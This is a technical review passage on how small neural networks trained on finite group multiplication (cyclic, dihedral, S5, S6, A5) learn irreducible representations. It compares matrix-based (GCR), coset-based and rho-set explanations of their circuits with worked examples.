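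### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues also trained the one-hidden-layer network and the one-layer transformer on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. The table gives the lowest and highest number of key irreps in each set of four runs.

| Group | Non-trivial irreps (real) | Key irreps, one hidden layer | Key irreps, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
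| C₁₁₈ | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| D₅₉ | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| D₆₁ | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| S₅ | 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| S₆ | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| A₅ | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

Transformers used fewer irreps, even though they have more parameters. The D₆₁ transformer with nine irreps had a test loss of 0.065, while the other three had losses below 0.00001, so its high count may reflect a still-incomplete solution. The same may be true of the A₅ transformer with three irreps, whose test loss was 0.195.

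No two networks trained on C₁₁₃ learned the same set of frequencies. The four transformers, for example, learned 16, 30 and 56; 43, 49, 52 and 53; 19, 25, 33 and 56; and 11, 12 and 18.

The high counts for the one-hidden-layer networks on cyclic groups are somewhat misleading, because many of the frequencies are doubles of others. The first C₁₁₈ run lists 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, followed by their doubles, 56, 20, 2, 24, 44 and 28. (Twice 31 is 62, which belongs to the same real irrep as 118 − 62 = 56.) Over the four C₁₁₃ runs, 27 of the 49 listed frequencies are doubles of another on the same list, compared with about ten expected by chance. As in the modular-addition transformers of Yip and colleagues, the doubles probably accompany the main frequencies rather than being learned independently. Without the doubles, the C₁₁₃ lists have four to eight frequencies each. The transformer lists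 for C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈ contain no doubles, so excluding doubles reduces the difference in counts between the architectures but doesn't eliminate it.

The other three groups have few enough irreps to show every run in full. Chughtai and colleagues list the irreps in the order each network learned them.

| Group and run | One hidden layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| S₅, 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | sign, standard-sign |
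| S₅, 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign |
| S₅, 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard |
| S₅, 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |
| S₆, 1 | 5d-b, standard-sign, 5d-a, standard | 5d-b |
| S₆, 2 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b |
| S₆, 3 | sign, standard-sign, 5d-a, 5d-b, standard | sign, 5d-b |
| S₆, 4 | sign, 5d-b, standard-sign, standard | sign, 5d-b |
| A₅, 1 | standard, 3d-a, 3d-b | 3d-a, 3d-b |
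| A₅, 2 | standard, 3d-a, 3d-b | 3d-a, 3d-b |
| A₅, 3 | 3d-a, 5d-a, standard | 5d-a, 3d-b, 3d-a |
| A₅, 4 | 5d-a, 3d-a, standard, 3d-b | standard |

On S₆, the standard, standard-sign, 5d-a and 5d-b irreps all have five dimensions. None of the eight networks learned any of the group's five larger irreps, which have 9 to 16 dimensions. The 6d irrep of S₅ splits into two irreps of A₅, 3d-a and 3d-b, when restricted to even permutations. No S₅ network learned 6d, but seven of the eight A₅ networks learned at least one of 3d-a and 3d-b.

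Two networks with the same irreps can still differ. Characters explain far more of the logit variance in the main S₅ network, which Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, than in the other one-hidden-layer network that has only sign and standard. They explain 59% of the variance in the two transformers with this pair, which is close to the second network's figure, so the main network is the exception among the four.

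### The order of learning

In the main S₅ network, the sign irrep appeared in the logits around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. The sign irrep also came first in all eight S₅ runs in the table and on average over the 50 seeds. A network can learn the sign irrep quickly because representing it takes only a few neurons.

The order is less regular outside S₅. The one-hidden-layer networks trained on dihedral groups learned the sign representation first in four runs, third in one, seventh in one and eighth in one, and one network never learned it. Two of the A₅ networks learned the four-dimensional standard irrep before the three-dimensional ones, and another began with the five-dimensional irrep. Networks tend to learn lower-dimensional irreps first, but not always.

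A network can generalize in stages if it learns one irrep long before the next. In the S₅ run whose test loss fell twice, the first fall came as a circuit for the standard irrep replaced the memorized solution, and the network learned the 5d-b irrep before the second.

A network can also lose an irrep during training. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment many times with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons. Width had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned, though they give no counts for each width. Networks consistently learned the sign irrep early, even if they later failed to generalize. But some small networks that had generalized dropped the sign late in training and replaced it with a higher-dimensional irrep. A list of the irreps in a finished network can therefore omit one that the network used earlier.

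### Variation that symmetry guarantees

Some of the differences between runs would occur even if every network solved the task in the same way. Suppose we relabel the numbers modulo 113 by multiplying each by 5. The task stays the same, since 5x + 5y = 5(x + y), but a wave of frequency 10 becomes a wave of frequency 2. Nothing in the one-hot inputs, the random starting weights or the random choice of training pairs favours one labelling over the other. Because 113 is prime, such relabellings can turn any frequency into any other, so all 56 must come up equally often over many runs. He and colleagues similarly prove that, on any abelian group, each neuron in their networks with squared activations is equally likely to settle on any of the non-trivial irreps.

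The fact that every C₁₁₃ network has its own frequencies is therefore weak evidence against strong universality. A fairer test is whether relabelling the elements can turn one network's set of frequencies into another's. Relabelling can't do this when the sets differ in size, as they do here even among the transformers.

Similar relabellings exist for every other group in the study except S₅. On D₅₉ and D₆₁ they can exchange any two of the two-dimensional irreps, and on A₅ they exchange 3d-a and 3d-b. S₆ has a symmetry found in no other symmetric group, which exchanges standard with one of 5d-a and 5d-b, and standard-sign with the other. On S₅, no relabelling exchanges any two irreps, so a network that learns standard differs from one that learns standard-sign by more than a relabelling. The 50 runs on S₅ are therefore the cleanest evidence in the study.

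Four seeds are too few to estimate reliably how often S₆ transformers learn each irrep. All four runs learned 5d-b and none learned standard or standard-sign, although by symmetry either standard or standard-sign must be exactly as common as 5d-b over many runs. If a transformer learns only one of 5d-b and its equally common counterpart, the chance that all four runs learn 5d-b is at most 1 in 16.

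### Larger samples and newer studies

Stander and colleagues provide the largest samples, with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. They sorted neurons by subgroup instead of by irrep, but some of their results carry over directly to irreps. Every network had at least two neurons for the sign and at least a few tied to the subgroups that fix one item. The weights of the latter neurons belong to the standard irrep. Many networks also used a mix of subgroups, often including some with only one or two neurons. The S₅ results agree with the prominence of sign and standard in the 50 runs.

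The results for S₆ conflict slightly, since one of the four one-hidden-layer networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained is not listed as learning the sign irrep. The S₆ networks of Stander and colleagues had a larger hidden layer and trained for less time, so they may have had more capacity to learn the sign irrep and less time to lose it.

In all 100 of the S₅ networks that Wu and colleagues trained, each neuron's weights belonged to a single irrep. But their more detailed explanation of how the neurons work together fitted only about half of the networks. Some of the others had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that they had learned poorer solutions. So the way neurons work together varies between runs, even when the group and training method are the same.

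He and colleagues instead measured the share of neurons that each irrep receives within one very wide network. On S₄, higher-dimensional irreps received more neurons, whereas the S₅ networks of Chughtai and colleagues never learned the largest irrep. In this theory, each neuron settles on its irrep independently of the others, so a wide enough network would contain every non-trivial irrep in nearly fixed proportions, and runs would differ little. The variation in the earlier experiments may therefore depend on the networks' limited width or on weight decay, which the theory leaves out. The comparison of widths up to 256 neurons showed no such convergence, but 256 may be far too few neurons to show it.

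The newest experiments cover more groups. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained two-layer transformers on six groups with 20 seeds each, including S₅ and D₁₆, the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all input pairs with the same product, found the strongest irrep in this average, and tracked how many units shared it. This measures when the units come to agree on an irrep, but not how often the networks learned each one. The D₁₆ networks put about half the power of these averages into one-dimensional irreps, which account for at most an eighth of the power of a random function on that group. D₁₆ has four such irreps, while D₅₉ and D₆₁ have only two, so results for one dihedral group may not carry over to another.

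No one can yet predict which irreps a particular run will learn. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents this as an open problem, since researchers still find out only by inspecting the trained network.

### Do the runs support weak universality?

The evidence against strong universality is solid, at least for features. A single pair of similarly trained networks with different irreps is enough to refute it, and the four S₅ transformers include such pairs. Two learned sign and standard, and the other two learned sign and standard-sign. The low threshold for key irreps doesn't explain the difference, because the two listed irreps account for more than 99% of the embedding weights in each network. This percentage doesn't depend on the GCR account, since it only measures how the embedding weights are distributed among irreps.

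It is harder to say whether two networks have different circuits. Stander and colleagues found neurons tied to a ten-element subgroup of S₅, a copy of the symmetry group of a pentagon. The neurons' weights lie in the irrep (3,2) in some runs and in (2,2,1) in others. Under the GCR account, these are two circuits, one for each irrep, but Stander and colleagues regard them as the same circuit because the neurons behave identically with respect to the subgroup's cosets. Some of the variation between runs could therefore disappear if the networks' computations were described differently.

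The case for weak universality also depends on how the claim is interpreted. Any network's weights can be built from irreps, because every function on a group is a sum of parts belonging to irreps. The claim is informative because most networks use only a few irreps and each neuron uses only one. Results from several hundred networks agree on this. A₅ provides weaker evidence than the other groups, since it has only four non-trivial irreps and one network used all of them.

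Chughtai and colleagues also conclude that all their networks implement the GCR algorithm. However, their measure of what a network has learned compares the logits only with the characters that GCR predicts. Stander and colleagues prove that counting shared cosets can also give scores that correlate with characters, so such a correlation does not by itself show that a network uses GCR. The runs therefore support weak universality for the features, but leave open whether the common family of circuits is the one that Chughtai and colleagues describe.

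## How can cosets explain the same networks?

Stander and colleagues reproduced almost all of the measurements behind the GCR algorithm in their own networks, trained on S₅ and S₆, but they couldn't find the matrix multiplication central to it. They concluded that the networks instead compute which cosets the product xy belongs to. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about how to interpret the measurements.

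Stander and colleagues also first observed that each neuron's weights concentrate on one irrep, but this alone didn't suggest a mechanism to them. They later noticed a neuron whose activations were nearly the same for all permutations in the same coset of F₂₀, a 20-element subgroup of S₅. F₂₀ has only six cosets, so about six numbers described the neuron's response to all 120 permutations. Other neurons showed the same pattern with other subgroups.

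The computation they propose has three steps:

1. The embeddings store which cosets of certain subgroups each input belongs to.
2. The hidden layer combines this information to determine whether xy belongs to particular cosets.
3. The unembedding gives the highest score to the one permutation that fits all the memberships.

### A neuron for one coset

Step 2 is difficult because the left cosets of x and y don't determine the left coset of xy unless the subgroup is normal. The networks solve this problem by using cosets of two conjugate subgroups, one for each input.

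The example in Stander and colleagues uses H₁ and H₅, the subgroups of S₅ that fix 1 and 5 respectively. Let j be the number that x sends to 1, and let k be the number to which y sends 5. Knowing j is the same as knowing which right coset of H₁ contains x, and knowing k is the same as knowing which left coset of H₅ contains y. In the product xy, y acts first and sends 5 to k. Then x sends k to 1 exactly when j = k, so that is also exactly when xy sends 5 to 1. When j and k differ, xy could send 5 to any of the other four numbers.

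A neuron can compare j and k by subtracting one from the other. In the example the pre-activation is 2(k − j), which the neuron could form by adding −2j for the left input and 2k for the right. It takes these values:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j = 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| j = 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| j = 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| j = 4 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
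| j = 5 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal mark the inputs whose product sends 5 to 1. (In the paper's reversed notation, the product sends 1 to 5.)

The ReLU then keeps the ten positive values and turns the ten negative ones into zeros, so the neuron outputs zero in 15 of the 25 cells. If the neuron is active, xy doesn't send 5 to 1. If it is inactive, the chance that xy sends 5 to 1 is only one in three, because each cell covers the same number of input pairs, 576.

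A second neuron with the opposite signs resolves the ambiguity. Its pre-activation is 2(j − k), so it is active in the ten cells where the first neuron's pre-activation is negative. The two outputs add up to |2(k − j)|, which is zero only on the diagonal. Stander and colleagues found that the number of neurons the networks assign to the same coset ranges from one to fifteen, with a median of about four.

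Any five different values would work in place of the numbers 1 to 5. But if the neuron used the same value for 2 and 3, its pre-activation would also be zero when j = 2 and k = 3, and a zero would no longer identify the coset.

The sign circuit works the same way, with A₅ as its subgroup. Its neurons compare the sign of x with the sign of y. For one-dimensional matrices, multiplying the matrices is the same operation as multiplying the cosets, so the sign neurons aren't evidence for one account over the other.

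### From 25 memberships to one permutation

One coset circuit determines only whether xy sends 5 to 1. A full set for S₅ has 25 circuits, one for each pair of numbers a and b, and each determines whether xy sends a to b. For each a, exactly one of the five circuits is inactive, and its b is the number xy sends a to, so the 25 circuits together identify the permutation. The subgroup F₂₀ also works, because membership in the 36 cosets shared among its six conjugates identifies every permutation.

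The unembedding can turn these memberships into logits by addition. Suppose that each active circuit lowers the logits of the candidates in its coset in proportion to its activation. Every candidate z belongs to five of the 25 cosets, one for each a. For the right answer, xy, all five circuits are inactive, so its logit is not lowered. Any other candidate differs from xy in at least two places, so at least two active circuits lower its logit below that of xy.

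A complete set of 25 circuits can work without the mirrored neurons. Across the five circuits that affect a candidate z, k and j each take every value from 1 to 5 once, so the five differences k − j add up to zero. Their positive and negative parts are then equal in size, and the neurons that respond only to positive differences produce exactly half the total that the pairs would. Stander and colleagues make a similar point about the real networks, in which the errors of individual neurons cancel when the unembedding adds them up.

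### Why do the logits resemble characters?

The main evidence for the GCR algorithm is that the networks' logits correlate with characters. Coset circuits produce the same correlation without multiplying any matrices.

Suppose for a moment that every active circuit lowers logits by 1. The logit of z is then minus the number of places where z and xy differ, which equals the number of places where they agree, minus 5. They agree wherever xyz⁻¹ leaves a number where it is. The character of the standard irrep counts exactly these numbers and subtracts 1. So the logit of z is

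χ(xyz⁻¹) − 4,

where χ is the standard character. The constant −4 is the same for all candidates and has no effect on the network's answer. In this simplest case, counting cosets and running the GCR algorithm give identical results.

Stander and colleagues prove a more general statement. A subgroup H gives a representation of the whole group by permuting the cosets of H. This representation always contains the trivial irrep. If it splits into the trivial irrep and just one other, then a function that counts memberships in cosets of H and its conjugates lies entirely in those two irreps. The function will usually correlate with the character of the non-trivial irrep, and the strength of the correlation depends on how the function uses the matrix entries.

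Real circuits don't all respond with equal strength. In the example, a pair of neurons outputs 2|k − j|, which ranges from 2 to 8 when the pair is active. Suppose a network uses such pairs for all 25 memberships, and both inputs are the identity permutation. Some of the candidates then get these scores:

| Candidate z | Coset score | Standard character |
|---|---|---|
| identity (right answer) | 0 | 4 |
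| swap 1 and 2 | −4 | 2 |
| swap 1 and 5 | −16 | 2 |
| cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1 | −16 | −1 |
| reverse the order of all five | −24 | 0 |

Other inputs give the same 120 scores, assigned to different candidates. The right answer still scores highest, but the scores are no longer a character, because a character would give the two swaps equal scores. The standard character explains 53% of the variance of these scores, and no other non-trivial character explains any. By Chughtai and colleagues' measure, the standard irrep would be this network's only key representation, and the network would appear to run the GCR algorithm imperfectly.

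That figure is within the 34% to 65% that they measured in all but one of their one-hidden-layer runs on S₅ and S₆. They attributed the unexplained part to imperfect multiplication by the ReLUs, but in the example the remaining 47% comes from differences in how strongly correct coset circuits respond. The example uses evenly spaced values and a perfectly regular set of circuits, so the close match in percentages shouldn't count for much. But the example does show that characters can fail to explain about half of the variance even when the coset circuits make no mistakes.

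### How closely do real neurons follow cosets?

To test whether neurons really follow cosets, Stander and colleagues defined a measure of coset concentration. For a function f on the group and a subgroup H, it is

C_H(f) = Σ Var[f on gH] / Var[f], summed over all cosets gH.

The measure is zero if f is constant on every coset of H. It was calculated for every subgroup of S₅, and each neuron was assigned to the subgroup with the lowest value.

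The formula as printed adds up the variances within the cosets rather than averaging them. If it averaged them, the measure could never exceed 1, so a value below 1 would mean very little. With a sum, the measure equals the number of cosets multiplied by the share of the variance that lies within cosets. H₅ has five cosets, so a score below 1 means that less than 20% of the variance lies within them and the rest lies between them. The subgroup that contains only the identity has to be left out, since each of its cosets is a single element and the measure is zero for every function. The whole group has only one coset, so it always scores 1.

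More than 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1, far more than one would expect if their weights were random within one irrep. If a neuron combined the 16 matrix entries of the standard irrep at random, on average only a quarter of its variance would lie between the cosets of H₅. The concentration on cosets is therefore a second regularity, beyond the concentration on irreps.

Stander and colleagues then removed the neurons that did not score below 1. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 runs on S₅. This confirms that the networks don't depend on the exceptions, but it is a weak test. If fewer than 0.8% of neurons are exceptions, a hidden layer of 128 has at most about one on average, and removing a single neuron usually doesn't reduce these networks' accuracy.

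Another set of ablations removed far more. Here they selected the neurons with more than 90% of their weight in a single irrep and compared two kinds of damaged network:

| Group | Networks | Accuracy with only the selected neurons | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₅ | 107 | 98.2% | 8% |
| S₆ | 24 | 100% | 4% |

The selected neurons perform nearly all of the network's computation. Stander and colleagues present this as evidence that coset circuits are both necessary and sufficient. But the selection depends on irreps, and the GCR account also predicts that the important neurons are those concentrated on one irrep, so the result would support either account.

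### Which findings count against GCR?

Stander and colleagues looked for a table of representation matrices in the embeddings and unembedding, and for a product of such matrices in the hidden layer. They found neither for any irrep except the sign. A failed search is weak evidence by itself, and it is also hard to say what would count as finding them. The weights of the neuron for H₁ and H₅ are, up to a constant, combinations of the standard irrep's matrix entries, so an observer with enough such neurons could recover the whole matrix even if the network never used it as a matrix.

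The concentration on cosets is stronger evidence, because nothing in the GCR algorithm requires a neuron's weights to be constant on cosets, and most combinations of matrix entries are not. But it doesn't contradict the algorithm, because Chughtai and colleagues never specified how the ReLUs multiply matrices larger than 1×1. Coset neurons could conceivably be part of how they do it.

The output weights also support the coset account. Unembedding weights had a correlation of 81.4% between neurons assigned to the same coset, but −0.2% between neurons whose subgroups are only conjugate to each other. Under the coset account, neurons for the same coset should raise and lower the same candidates, while neurons for different cosets should have little in common. In a perfectly regular set of 25 circuits, the average correlation between different cosets would be about −4%. Under the GCR account,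 all these neurons help to multiply matrices of the same irrep, so there is no evident reason for them to form such distinct clusters.

The argument from counting circuits is less persuasive. If each irrep had its own circuit, as in the GCR account, S₅ could have at most six useful ones. Stander and colleagues point out that subgroups don't correspond to irreps one to one. They calculated how the indicator function of each subgroup, which is 1 on the subgroup and 0 elsewhere, divides among the non-trivial irreps. These are five of the 17 kinds of subgroup they list:

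| Subgroup of S₅ | Size | Share of each non-trivial irrep |
|---|---|---|
| A₅, the even permutations | 60 | sign 100% |
| S₄, fixing one number | 24 | standard 100% |
| F₂₀ | 20 | (2,2,1) 100% |
| A₄, even permutations fixing one number | 12 | standard 44%, standard-sign 44%, sign 11% |
| D₁₀, symmetries of a pentagon | 10 | (3,2) 45%, (2,2,1) 45%, sign 9% |

(The paper prints 1% for the last figure, but the shares have to add up to 100%.) Only the first three kinds of subgroup match a single irrep. The even split for D₁₀ explains why neurons tied to this subgroup can use either five-dimensional irrep. But whether these neurons form one circuit or two depends partly on how we classify circuits, and the answer doesn't establish which computation takes place.

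The paper also compares the total numbers of subgroups and irreps in larger symmetric groups, in a table with mislabelled rows and columns. Its conclusion that subgroups far outnumber irreps is right, since even the 19 conjugacy classes of subgroups in S₅ outnumber the group's irreps. But the number of subgroups that exist is weak evidence of how many the networks use.

The correlation between logits and characters, the concentration of weights on a few irreps and the large ablations are therefore compatible with both accounts. Stander and colleagues acknowledge this about the Fourier evidence, and they favour cosets because of the results of causal interventions, in which they altered parts of the computation. They think the GCR account went wrong because it lacked a precise mechanism for multiplying matrices in a single layer, which left Chughtai and colleagues little to test in detail.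 Neither Chughtai nor Nanda appears to have published a reply.

### What do cosets leave unexplained?

Wu and colleagues also found that neurons concentrate on cosets in all the networks they examined, but they argue that this isn't enough to explain why a network gets the right answer. Many choices of weights make the pre-activation zero whenever xy is in the coset. Some of them also make it nearly zero for many other inputs, and a network with those weights would perform badly. The coset account constrains the output weights even less, requiring only that they be lower inside the coset than outside. It also doesn't mention the output bias that Wu and colleagues' networks have.

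They worked out extra conditions that would guarantee perfect accuracy:

- The output weights of each neuron are equal for all candidates outside its coset, and lower for every candidate inside.
- The output bias is zero.
- There are enough cosets to single out every group element, and for each of them at least one neuron is active whenever xy lies outside it.

The worked example with 25 pairs of neurons meets all three conditions. Stander and colleagues didn't check how closely their networks meet them, and the networks Wu and colleagues trained don't match them closely. So the coset account describes a method that works, but the trained networks follow it only approximately, and the account doesn't explain why that is good enough.

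Cosets also don't explain why each neuron uses only one irrep. A function that is constant on the cosets of A₄ can mix the standard, standard-sign and sign irreps in any proportion, and can include a constant, which belongs to the trivial irrep. Wu and colleagues attribute both regularities to one structure that neither earlier account had identified.

A more recent experiment tested whether networks hold any information about cosets beyond what their irreps supply. *How a network learns a finite group*, a forum post from 2026, compares networks trained on two groups of 104 elements, one dihedral and the other dicyclic. The two groups have the same characters but different subgroups. In the experiment, a linear classifier learned to predict from a transformer's activations which coset of a normal subgroup contains xy. A second classifier had access only to the irreps that the network used.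 Over seven normal subgroups and 105 random seeds, the first classifier did no better than the second. With 31 seeds of a one-hidden-layer network, the average difference was also indistinguishable from zero.

Stander and colleagues would also expect this result, although the author takes it as clear evidence against the coset account. They prove that a function that is constant on cosets is a sum of parts from particular irreps. A network that computes with cosets would therefore hold the coset information inside the irreps it uses, and the second classifier could find it there. The experiment also covers only normal subgroups, while the S₅ circuits in dispute mostly use subgroups that aren't normal, such as H₁ and H₅.

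## Can the matrix account and the coset account both be right?

The matrix account is based on the fact that each neuron's weights belong to one irrep, and the coset account on the fact that those weights are nearly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues traced both facts to the same structure. For each irrep it uses, a network learns a small set of vectors that the irrep's matrices only permute, and each neuron compares two of these vectors. Both accounts are therefore right about single neurons, but their explanations of how the neurons work together are wrong or incomplete.

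### Vectors that a group only shuffles

The triangle is the simplest example. In the two-dimensional irrep of S₃, the six matrices rotate or flip the plane, and they move most vectors to six different places. But a vector from the centre of the triangle to a corner has only three destinations, the corners, because one of the flips leaves it where it is.

For an irrep ρ, Wu and colleagues define a ρ-set as a finite set B of vectors such that ρ(g)b is in B for every b in B and every group element g.

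They extracted several of these sets from the weights of trained networks. A network trained on S₄ had learned the four corners of a tetrahedron. The 24 matrices of one three-dimensional irrep of S₄ are the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, and each permutes the corners. A network trained on A₅ had learned the 12 corners of an icosahedron, which has 60 rotations, one for each element of A₅.

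For the standard irrep of S₅, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, the next case after the triangle in two dimensions and the tetrahedron in three. They are the coordinate vectors of five-dimensional space, each with its part along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) removed. The first is b₁ = (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5), and each of the other vectors bᵢ has 4/5 in position i and −1/5 elsewhere. A permutation that sends 5 to 3 moves b₅ to b₃.

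The stabilizer of b₅ connects the irrep to cosets. It is H₅, the subgroup of permutations that fix 5. Two permutations move b₅ to the same vector exactly when they belong to the same left coset of H₅, so the five vectors correspond to the five cosets. In general, the number of vectors the group can move b to, multiplied by the size of b's stabilizer, equals the size of the group. For S₅ this is 5 × 24 = 120, and for the icosahedron it is 12 × 5 = 60, since five rotations (counting the identity) leave a given corner in place.

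Applying all the matrices of ρ to any vector produces a ρ-set. For most vectors in the standard irrep of S₅, this set has 120 elements, because only the identity fixes the vector. The sets that the networks learn are special because they have fewer elements.

### The ρ-set circuit

Each neuron in a ρ-set circuit has two vectors, b and b′, from the set B. All neurons in the circuit also share a third vector, a, which need not belong to B. Up to scale, the neuron's weights are

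w_l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a,
w_r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′,
w_u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′.

The matrices are orthogonal, so bᵀρ(x)a equals the dot product of a with ρ(x⁻¹)b, which is also a vector in B. Each vector in B has a number, its dot product with a. The left weight is the number for ρ(x⁻¹)b and the right weight is minus the number for ρ(y)b′, so the neuron subtracts the second number from the first.

If a assigns a different number to each vector in B, the pre-activation is zero exactly when ρ(x⁻¹)b = ρ(y)b′, that is, when xy moves b′ to b. The elements that move b′ to b form a coset, so this is a coset neuron of the kind Stander and colleagues described.

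The circuit has a neuron for every pair (b, b′), including pairs in which the two vectors are the same. A set of five vectors therefore needs 25 neurons. Networks often assign several neurons to one pair, but scale them so that every pair has the same total strength. Together the neurons contribute this to the logit of a candidate z:

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[ bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′ ], summed over all b and b′ in B.

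The next step is a change of variables. Let c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. As b runs through all of B, so does c, because ρ(x⁻¹) only shuffles the set. The same is true of b′ and c′. The sum can therefore run over c and c′ instead. Inside the ReLU, the difference becomes aᵀc − aᵀc′. Outside it, b = ρ(x)c and b′ = ρ(y⁻¹)c′, so

bᵀρ(z)b′ = cᵀρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)c′ = cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′.

The logit is then

f(z | x, y) = −Σ cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ · ReLU[ aᵀ(c − c′) ], summed over all c and c′ in B.

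The inputs no longer appear in the ReLU, and the expression depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. The element x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity exactly when z = xy, so the correct answer gets the same score whatever the inputs are. On S₅, all 14,400 pairs of inputs produce the same 120 scores, and only the assignment of scores to candidates changes. One pair of inputs is therefore enough to check an exact circuit, so Wu and colleagues can compute their accuracy guarantees with little computation. The architecture doesn't guarantee this symmetry, and trained networks have it only approximately.

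The last formula contains the matrix product ρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹), but no neuron computes this product or stores any part of ρ(xy). Each neuron only subtracts two numbers. The product appears when the unembedding adds up all the neurons, because the matrices of x and y permute a set that the neurons cover completely.

The sign circuit is the smallest case. The matrices of the sign irrep are the numbers 1 and −1, and B is the set {1, −1}. If a = 1 and s and t are the signs of x and y, the four pairs give ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s), ReLU(s + t) and ReLU(−s − t). These are the four types of sign neuron that Chughtai and colleagues found, and the formula for w_u also gives them the right output signs. For this irrep alone, a network can give the first two types a different strength from the last two and use the output bias to correct the difference. If the strength of either pair of types is zero,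 the result is the version with only two neurons.

### A worked example on S₅

For the standard irrep, let a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). The entries of a sum to zero, so a lies in the irrep's four-dimensional space, and its dot product with each bᵢ is the i-th entry of a.

The neuron for b₁ and b₅ looks up two of these entries. Its left weight depends on the number j that x sends to 1, and its right weight on the number k to which y sends 5:

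| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left weight, for each value of j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right weight, for each value of k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stander and colleagues give these same ten values for their example neuron, the one for the subgroups that fix 1 and 5. The two weights add up to the pre-activation, 2(k − j).

The ρ-set circuit also determines the output weights, which the coset account left unspecified. The dot product of two vectors in B is 4/5 if they are the same and −1/5 if they differ. The output weight is therefore −4/5 for every candidate that sends 5 to 1, and 1/5 for every other candidate.

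Adding up all 25 neurons takes two steps. The outputs of the 25 ReLUs always total 40, whatever the inputs are. If every neuron had an output weight of 1/5, each candidate would get 40/5 = 8. But each candidate z belongs to the cosets of five neurons, whose output weights are lower by 1, so the outputs of those five have to come off the 8. Writing u for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ and aᵢ for the i-th entry of a, the result is

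f(z | x, y) = 8 − Σ ReLU[ a_u(i) − aᵢ ], summed over i = 1 to 5.

For the correct answer, u is the identity, so nothing is subtracted and the logit is 8. For the candidate z = xuy where u swaps 1 and 2, the entry at i = 1 falls from 4 to 2, which contributes nothing after the ReLU. The entry at i = 2 rises from 2 to 4, so the logit is 8 − 2 = 6. If u instead swaps 1 and 5, the rise is from −4 to 4, so the logit is 8 − 8 = 0.

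The formula also shows that the circuit works for any other choice of a. The subtracted terms are never negative, so no candidate can score higher than the right answer. If the five entries are all different, no candidate can tie with it either. This is because a permutation u only rearranges the entries, so the rises and falls cancel, and any u other than the identity causes at least one rise.

Wu and colleagues prove the first of these statements for irreps like the standard one, where the permutation of the vectors in B splits into that irrep and a part that the group leaves fixed. The six vectors that belong to the 20-element subgroup F₂₀ also meet this condition. For other irreps, Wu and colleagues give only a heuristic argument. The ReLU factor is zero whenever c = c′, and these pairs have the largest dot products for the right answer, so the circuit never subtracts the terms that would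 hurt the right answer most.

### Why the scores are only partly a character

Both the GCR algorithm and the ρ-set circuit score candidates by a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹). (GCR uses the character of xyz⁻¹, but on S₅ that equals the character of x⁻¹zy⁻¹.) GCR adds up the diagonal entries, which gives the trace, whereas the weights in the ρ-set circuit depend on a and B.

In the example, the standard character is 2 for every swap, but the circuit's logits for the ten swaps are 0, 2, 4 or 6, depending on how far apart the two entries of a are. The ten logits average 4, twice the character. For every other type of permutation, too, the average logit is twice the character, but individual logits vary around that average.

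The logits have a variance of 7.6 over all 120 candidates, and the character accounts for 4 of that, or about 53%. The earlier coset-counting example gave the same percentage because its scores differ from these only by a factor of 2 and a constant. The character should therefore fit the logits of an exact ρ-set circuit only partially.

The quality of the fit depends on a. Across other choices of a, it ranges from 25%, when the entries take only two different values, to about 57%. These limits apply to a single exact circuit on the five vectors. A real network usually adds other irreps, such as the sign, and a character fits the sign's part of the logits perfectly.

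Even so, the upper limit implies that the standard part of the main S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues does not come from one exact circuit on five vectors. In that network, the standard character alone explains about 59% of the variance of all the logits, and the sign explains another 26%. With one exact circuit, the standard character could not explain so much. The network may instead use a mixture of several directions for a. If a network had one complete copy of the circuit for every reordering of a's entries, the scatter within each type of permutation would average out, and the sum would be an exact multiple of the character. The output that GCR predicts is thus a limiting case of the ρ-set circuit, in which a points in many directions instead of one.

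### Finding the pattern in trained weights

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, an earlier version of the same paper, describe how they arrived at the circuit. They began where the matrix account had stopped. For each neuron, they checked that a single irrep explained most of the variance in all three weight functions, typically more than 90%. They then used regression to find the matrices A, B and C for which

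w_l(x) ≈ tr(ρ(x)A), w_r(y) ≈ tr(ρ(y)B), w_u(z) ≈ tr(ρ(z)C).

For the standard irrep, this reduces the neuron's 360 weights to three 4 × 4 matrices. They first found that C is close to a positive multiple of BA, a relation they guessed from how the networks of Yip and colleagues add numbers.

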